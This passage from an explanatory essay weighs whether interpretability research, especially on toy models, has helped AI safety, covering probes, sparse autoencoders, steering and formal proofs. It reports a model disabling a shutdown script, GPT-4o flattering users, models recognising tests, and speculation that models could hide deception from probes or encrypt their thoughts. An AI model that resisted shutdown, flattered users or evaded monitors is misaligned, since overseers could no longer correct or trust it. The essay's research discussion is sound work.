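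This is good evidence that working with internals can help safety, and perhaps that it can beat the alternatives. The obvious alternative is more realistic tests, but these are hard to write when a model can recognise text written by another model. Google DeepMind could not think of a method it expected to work better than steering in this case.

However, the link to small models is weak. Sparse autoencoders did not beat a vector made from one pair of prompts, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for concepts. Steering relies on the idea that models represent concepts as directions, but researchers were studying such directions in word embeddings by 2016, before the toy model of superposition. The team also did not need to know how the model recognised a test, so Google DeepMind classifies the work as using model internals for control, not as interpretability.

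### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported discouraging results from a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They reasoned that if the method would one day support ambitious safety work, it should already do something that simpler methods could not.

They compared it with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

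score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Training adjusts the weights so that harmful requests get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The rival method, a *sparse probe*, made the same kind of calculation but could use only a few features, which came from an autoencoder.

The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. A linear probe can use any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. In an early version of the data, for instance, only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have learned to use question marks to identify harmless prompts.

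The researchers trained the probes for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included *jailbreaks*, wording designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating a text in capitals.

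The performance measure was the chance that a random harmful prompt would score higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Sparse probe, one feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| Sparse probe, about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
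| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the original activations | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The last row suggests that the autoencoder had discarded useful information. If that difference is on the same scale as the other scores, the probe went from misranking about one pair in 1,000 to misranking about one in 20. Extra training on chat data improved the autoencoders but closed only about half the gap between the single-feature probe and the linear probe.

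### Why the autoencoders lost

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The autoencoder may lack some of the directions that matter, or blur them together. Even a perfect autoencoder might fail if "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as important ones, so a probe limited to a few features could still rely on the accidental patterns. Better training could add missing directions, but it could not make harmful intent a simple combination of the model's concepts.

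The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The researchers discovered the question-mark problem by looking at autoencoder features, then removed such patterns from the data before training either kind of probe, so the linear probe benefited too. But autoencoders may not have been necessary for this, since *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods could also find accidental patterns and poor-quality data. It also reports that autoencoders sometimes outperformed other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

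Smith and colleagues mention an exception in work on detecting biological misuse, where autoencoder probes had a slight advantage. They still gave the method lower priority, citing other disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, but thought it promising for investigating mysterious failures. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Labelled examples and a linear probe may be enough when someone already knows what to look for, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no examples to label.

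Linear probes also work on activations, so their success is evidence that a model's internals are useful for safety. Smith and colleagues think probes could monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour with little computation. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. But a linear probe is an ordinary statistical classifier that owes little to anyone's understanding of toy networks, so its success doesn't show that studying small models made internals useful.

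### The argument from complexity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has long been sceptical of the mechanistic approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. Meteorologists study pressure and temperature instead of following every molecule in the atmosphere. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons instead of building up from single neurons and circuits.

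They also argue that an advanced model is probably too large to compress into an explanation that a person could keep in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill less than a kilobyte, which would be compression by a factor of a billion. If that were possible, they suggest, people could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. An explanation that short would also have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

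The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model in a paragraph, but many questions about a model need only a partial explanation. The point about unusual cases is more serious, since a hidden trojan is an unusual case by design. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which looks for directions that represent high-level properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. But the point about unusual cases applies equally to this method, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more than a circuit does.

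Their other evidence is a list of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed:

- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a model's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset, the sentences that activated it most were of other kinds.
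- The Chinchilla study took months and produced only a partial explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Some items on the list support that conclusion better than others. Saliency maps don't try to recover an algorithm, so their failure reveals little about methods that do. The Chinchilla result is more relevant because it shows how much work even a partial explanation of a large model can take. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came later in 2025 and partly supports their position, since the successful tool was a direction across many neurons and not a circuit.

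The two approaches may overlap more than the argument implies. A reader of the article described a study of a 3-billion-weight model further trained on Marcus Aurelius. The researchers removed 15 features that this training had produced, one at a time, and 13 had almost no effect. They also tested five groups of features that tended to be active together, and three of the groups had two to seven times the effect of the strongest single feature. This is one team's account of its own work, but it suggests that people can use a mechanistic tool to find the larger patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want to study.

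### Benefits that went elsewhere

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), who works on language and AI at Stanford, replies to several kinds of sceptic. He argues that because neural networks are closed, deterministic, and designed and built by people, they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He also argues that interpretability sometimes leads to better AI. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads, which he says led to better *state space models*, an alternative to transformers.

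That example fits the second claim well but the third badly. The finding came from a two-layer toy model and then helped people design language models. But better designs make language models more capable, and they improve safety only if they also make the models easier to control, which Potts doesn't claim. So the example shows a benefit from toy models, as Casper's critics expected, but doesn't resolve his doubt.

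On safety itself, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. In 2025, a version of GPT-4o began flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, mechanistic analysis played no part. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to.

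He also said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs to test its behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 assessment is an early example of those tests beginning to fail. It supports keeping interpretability in reserve more than relying on it now, because most of the assessment still consisted of observing what the model did.

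### Casper's later scorecard

Casper returned to the subject in 2024 and sorted interpretability research into five levels of rigour. The lowest was making claims without testing them. The next three were basic science, demonstrations on toy or hand-picked problems, and engineering that beats other methods. The highest was a *net safety benefit*, meaning that a tool is competitive and helps safety more than it helps capability. He thought nobody had reached that level.

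At the level below, Casper praised research that extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to expert players. He called it possibly the most impressive interpretability research so far, because it was useful and would have been hard to do another way. It has no obvious connection to safety, though. He also praised a project that used sparse autoencoders to find and reduce gender bias in a small transformer, but classed it as a toy demonstration.

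Casper was more optimistic than his earlier posts might suggest. Nanda had set up a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders or similar methods would beat other methods at a practical task within about a year, and Casper thought the market's estimate of 63 per cent was surprisingly low. But in Google DeepMind's comparison the following March, sparse autoencoders did not beat other methods, at least at detecting harmful requests.

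This scorecard predates both the auditing game and the assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't cover them. By Casper's standards, the auditing game would probably still count as a demonstration on a constructed problem. The Sonnet assessment is more plausibly competitive engineering. It may also help safety more than capability, since removing a model's awareness of tests does little to make it more capable. But a company could use a more trustworthy assessment to release a powerful model sooner, and nobody has measured whether that happens.

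Casper expected interpretability to favour safety if it became useful, because he thought these methods would make it much easier to remove a model's abilities than to add new ones. He worried that AI companies would use the methods for both purposes and that outsiders would find it hard to monitor them. He wrote that he might have spent too much time on the field's failures and too little on what would follow if it succeeded.

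### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

By December 2025, two of the field's best-known groups had publicly stated different ideas about what to do next. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how networks work. The team now starts with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then chooses a *proxy task*, a similar problem that can be measured in current models. It tries the simplest methods first. The team credits Casper and others with making many of these points earlier.

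The researchers' investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why they prefer simple methods. The model was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers did not need to look inside the model to find out why. They read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more, though its behaviour could have looked like self-preservation. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

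Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal as his personal view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they can mislead. Full understanding would be like a proper debugger, which quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know she was making. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

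The two sides also measure progress differently. Gao would measure how well explanations do on tests such as causal scrubbing. He admits that every existing method scores zero by the strictest measures, but he regards this as a reason to keep improving the methods. Google DeepMind distrusts measures that assess only the explanation. Its researchers spent much of 2024 reducing the error in sparse autoencoders' reconstructions of activations, but a somewhat smaller error doesn't show whether a tool can find a hidden goal. They later concluded that they had learned much more from trying to put the autoencoders to use.

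Practical tasks can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a test and still miss every careful liar. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and calls the whole approach of judging interpretability by practical tasks "quietly broken".

A commenter on Gao's post pointed out that if developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may have become honest, or its deception may have become harder to detect. The commenter thought deeper understanding might be less vulnerable to this problem, because developers could correct the cause of the deception instead of the signal the probe detects. Another commenter replied that this understated the danger, since in the worst case a model might encrypt its thoughts.

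### What each side wants from toy models

Gao sees explaining small models as a step toward explaining larger ones. If researchers could fully explain GPT-1, a language model from 2018, they would learn a lot about how to explain GPT-2. They might find recurring patterns that they could use to make their methods more efficient. On this view, a method that will never work on the largest models can still be valuable, because researchers can learn from it what to look for.

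Gao cites shrinking circuits as evidence of progress. The 2022 circuit for supplying "Mary" in GPT-2 used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His group's circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity use only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But those circuits come from models that the group trained to be readable, which Gao acknowledges makes the comparison harder. He expects that people could extend the method to existing models.

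Google DeepMind considers toy models, and even GPT-2 small, too artificial to be a good starting point for open-ended research, because researchers can easily end up explaining quirks that don't appear in advanced models. The team doesn't rule such projects out, but it wants a convincing account of how the work will help and a task that would show whether it has. It thinks studying a model very unlike future systems is mainly useful for learning which methods work, since facts about that model will seldom matter for safety. This is close to what Casper asked for in 2023.

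One commenter objected that nobody could have met such a requirement for the greatest scientific discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. The objection is historically fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much of a limited budget to spend on toy models. Some members of the Google DeepMind team also want a larger share of research to be driven by curiosity. The team agrees that part of the field should work this way, but thinks too much of it already does.

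Gao's goal is also harder to define than a practical task. A critic asked what "fully understand" could mean for a model that contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. It might mean that a person could answer any given question about the model after enough study, but to be certain of an answer, she would have to rule out anything elsewhere in the model that could overturn it, and so would again face too much detail. If she only needs answers that are more reliable than those from simpler methods, the critic saw little reason to call the goal ambitious.

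The disagreement is therefore more about how long to wait for results than about whether toy models can teach people anything. Google DeepMind wants work that pays off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive in two to five. Gao's ladder could be the better plan if people have longer than that, or if AI can do much of the work. An explanation of GPT-1 that passed his own tests would be a useful milestone, because it would show progress long before anyone could apply the method to a dangerous model.

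### Proving an extracted program safe

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more demanding use of interpretability in 2023. A network would learn a task, software would extract a program from it, and a computer would prove that the program met a safety requirement. If this worked, toy models would have helped safety directly, since researchers have developed extraction methods on them.

The proposal is attractive because a small, trusted program can routinely check a proof, even though finding one can be extremely hard. People wouldn't have to read the extracted program, however long it was, or trust the AI that produced it. The MIPS work on binary addition has already shown that the steps can be combined for a simple task.

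If people keep using the network rather than the program, the proof applies only to inputs on which the two agree. Even if they agree on 99.99 per cent of random inputs, an attacker can search for the ones on which they differ. Casper's doubts about proofs apply here, because a change too small for a person to notice may be enough to make the network and the program differ. A proof would have to rule out every such input.

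If people use the program instead of the network, the mismatch no longer matters. But the program then has to do everything they wanted the network to do. No one has extracted a program that could replace a modern language model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is most convincing here. The program could be long, since a computer would read it, but it would still need to handle the unusual cases that make the network so large.

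Even a perfect extraction would leave the question of what to prove. For addition, the requirement fits on one line. For an image classifier, a common requirement is that small changes to a picture should not change its label. If *f* is the classifier, *x* the original picture and *ε* the largest permitted change to any pixel, then:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*

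This requirement is precise enough to prove, but a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would satisfy it. The requirement doesn't cover whether the label is right, because nobody has a formula for what a cat looks like.

Safety is harder to define than a concept like "cat". In Google DeepMind's data, a request for dangerous instructions was labeled harmful, but a request to count the words in the same text was not. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may also depend on the values of the people who label the examples. A probe can learn from such examples without a definition, but it provides no guarantee. A proof can provide one, but only after someone has written a definition, and an AI could satisfy a bad definition while still doing what it was meant to prevent.

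Narrower requirements are easier to write. A company might want an AI agent never to delete a file without permission, or never to spend more than a fixed amount. But ordinary software outside the network can enforce many rules like these by blocking the action. This software is much smaller than the network, so proving it correct may be more practical than extracting a program from the network, and doesn't require anyone to understand the network.
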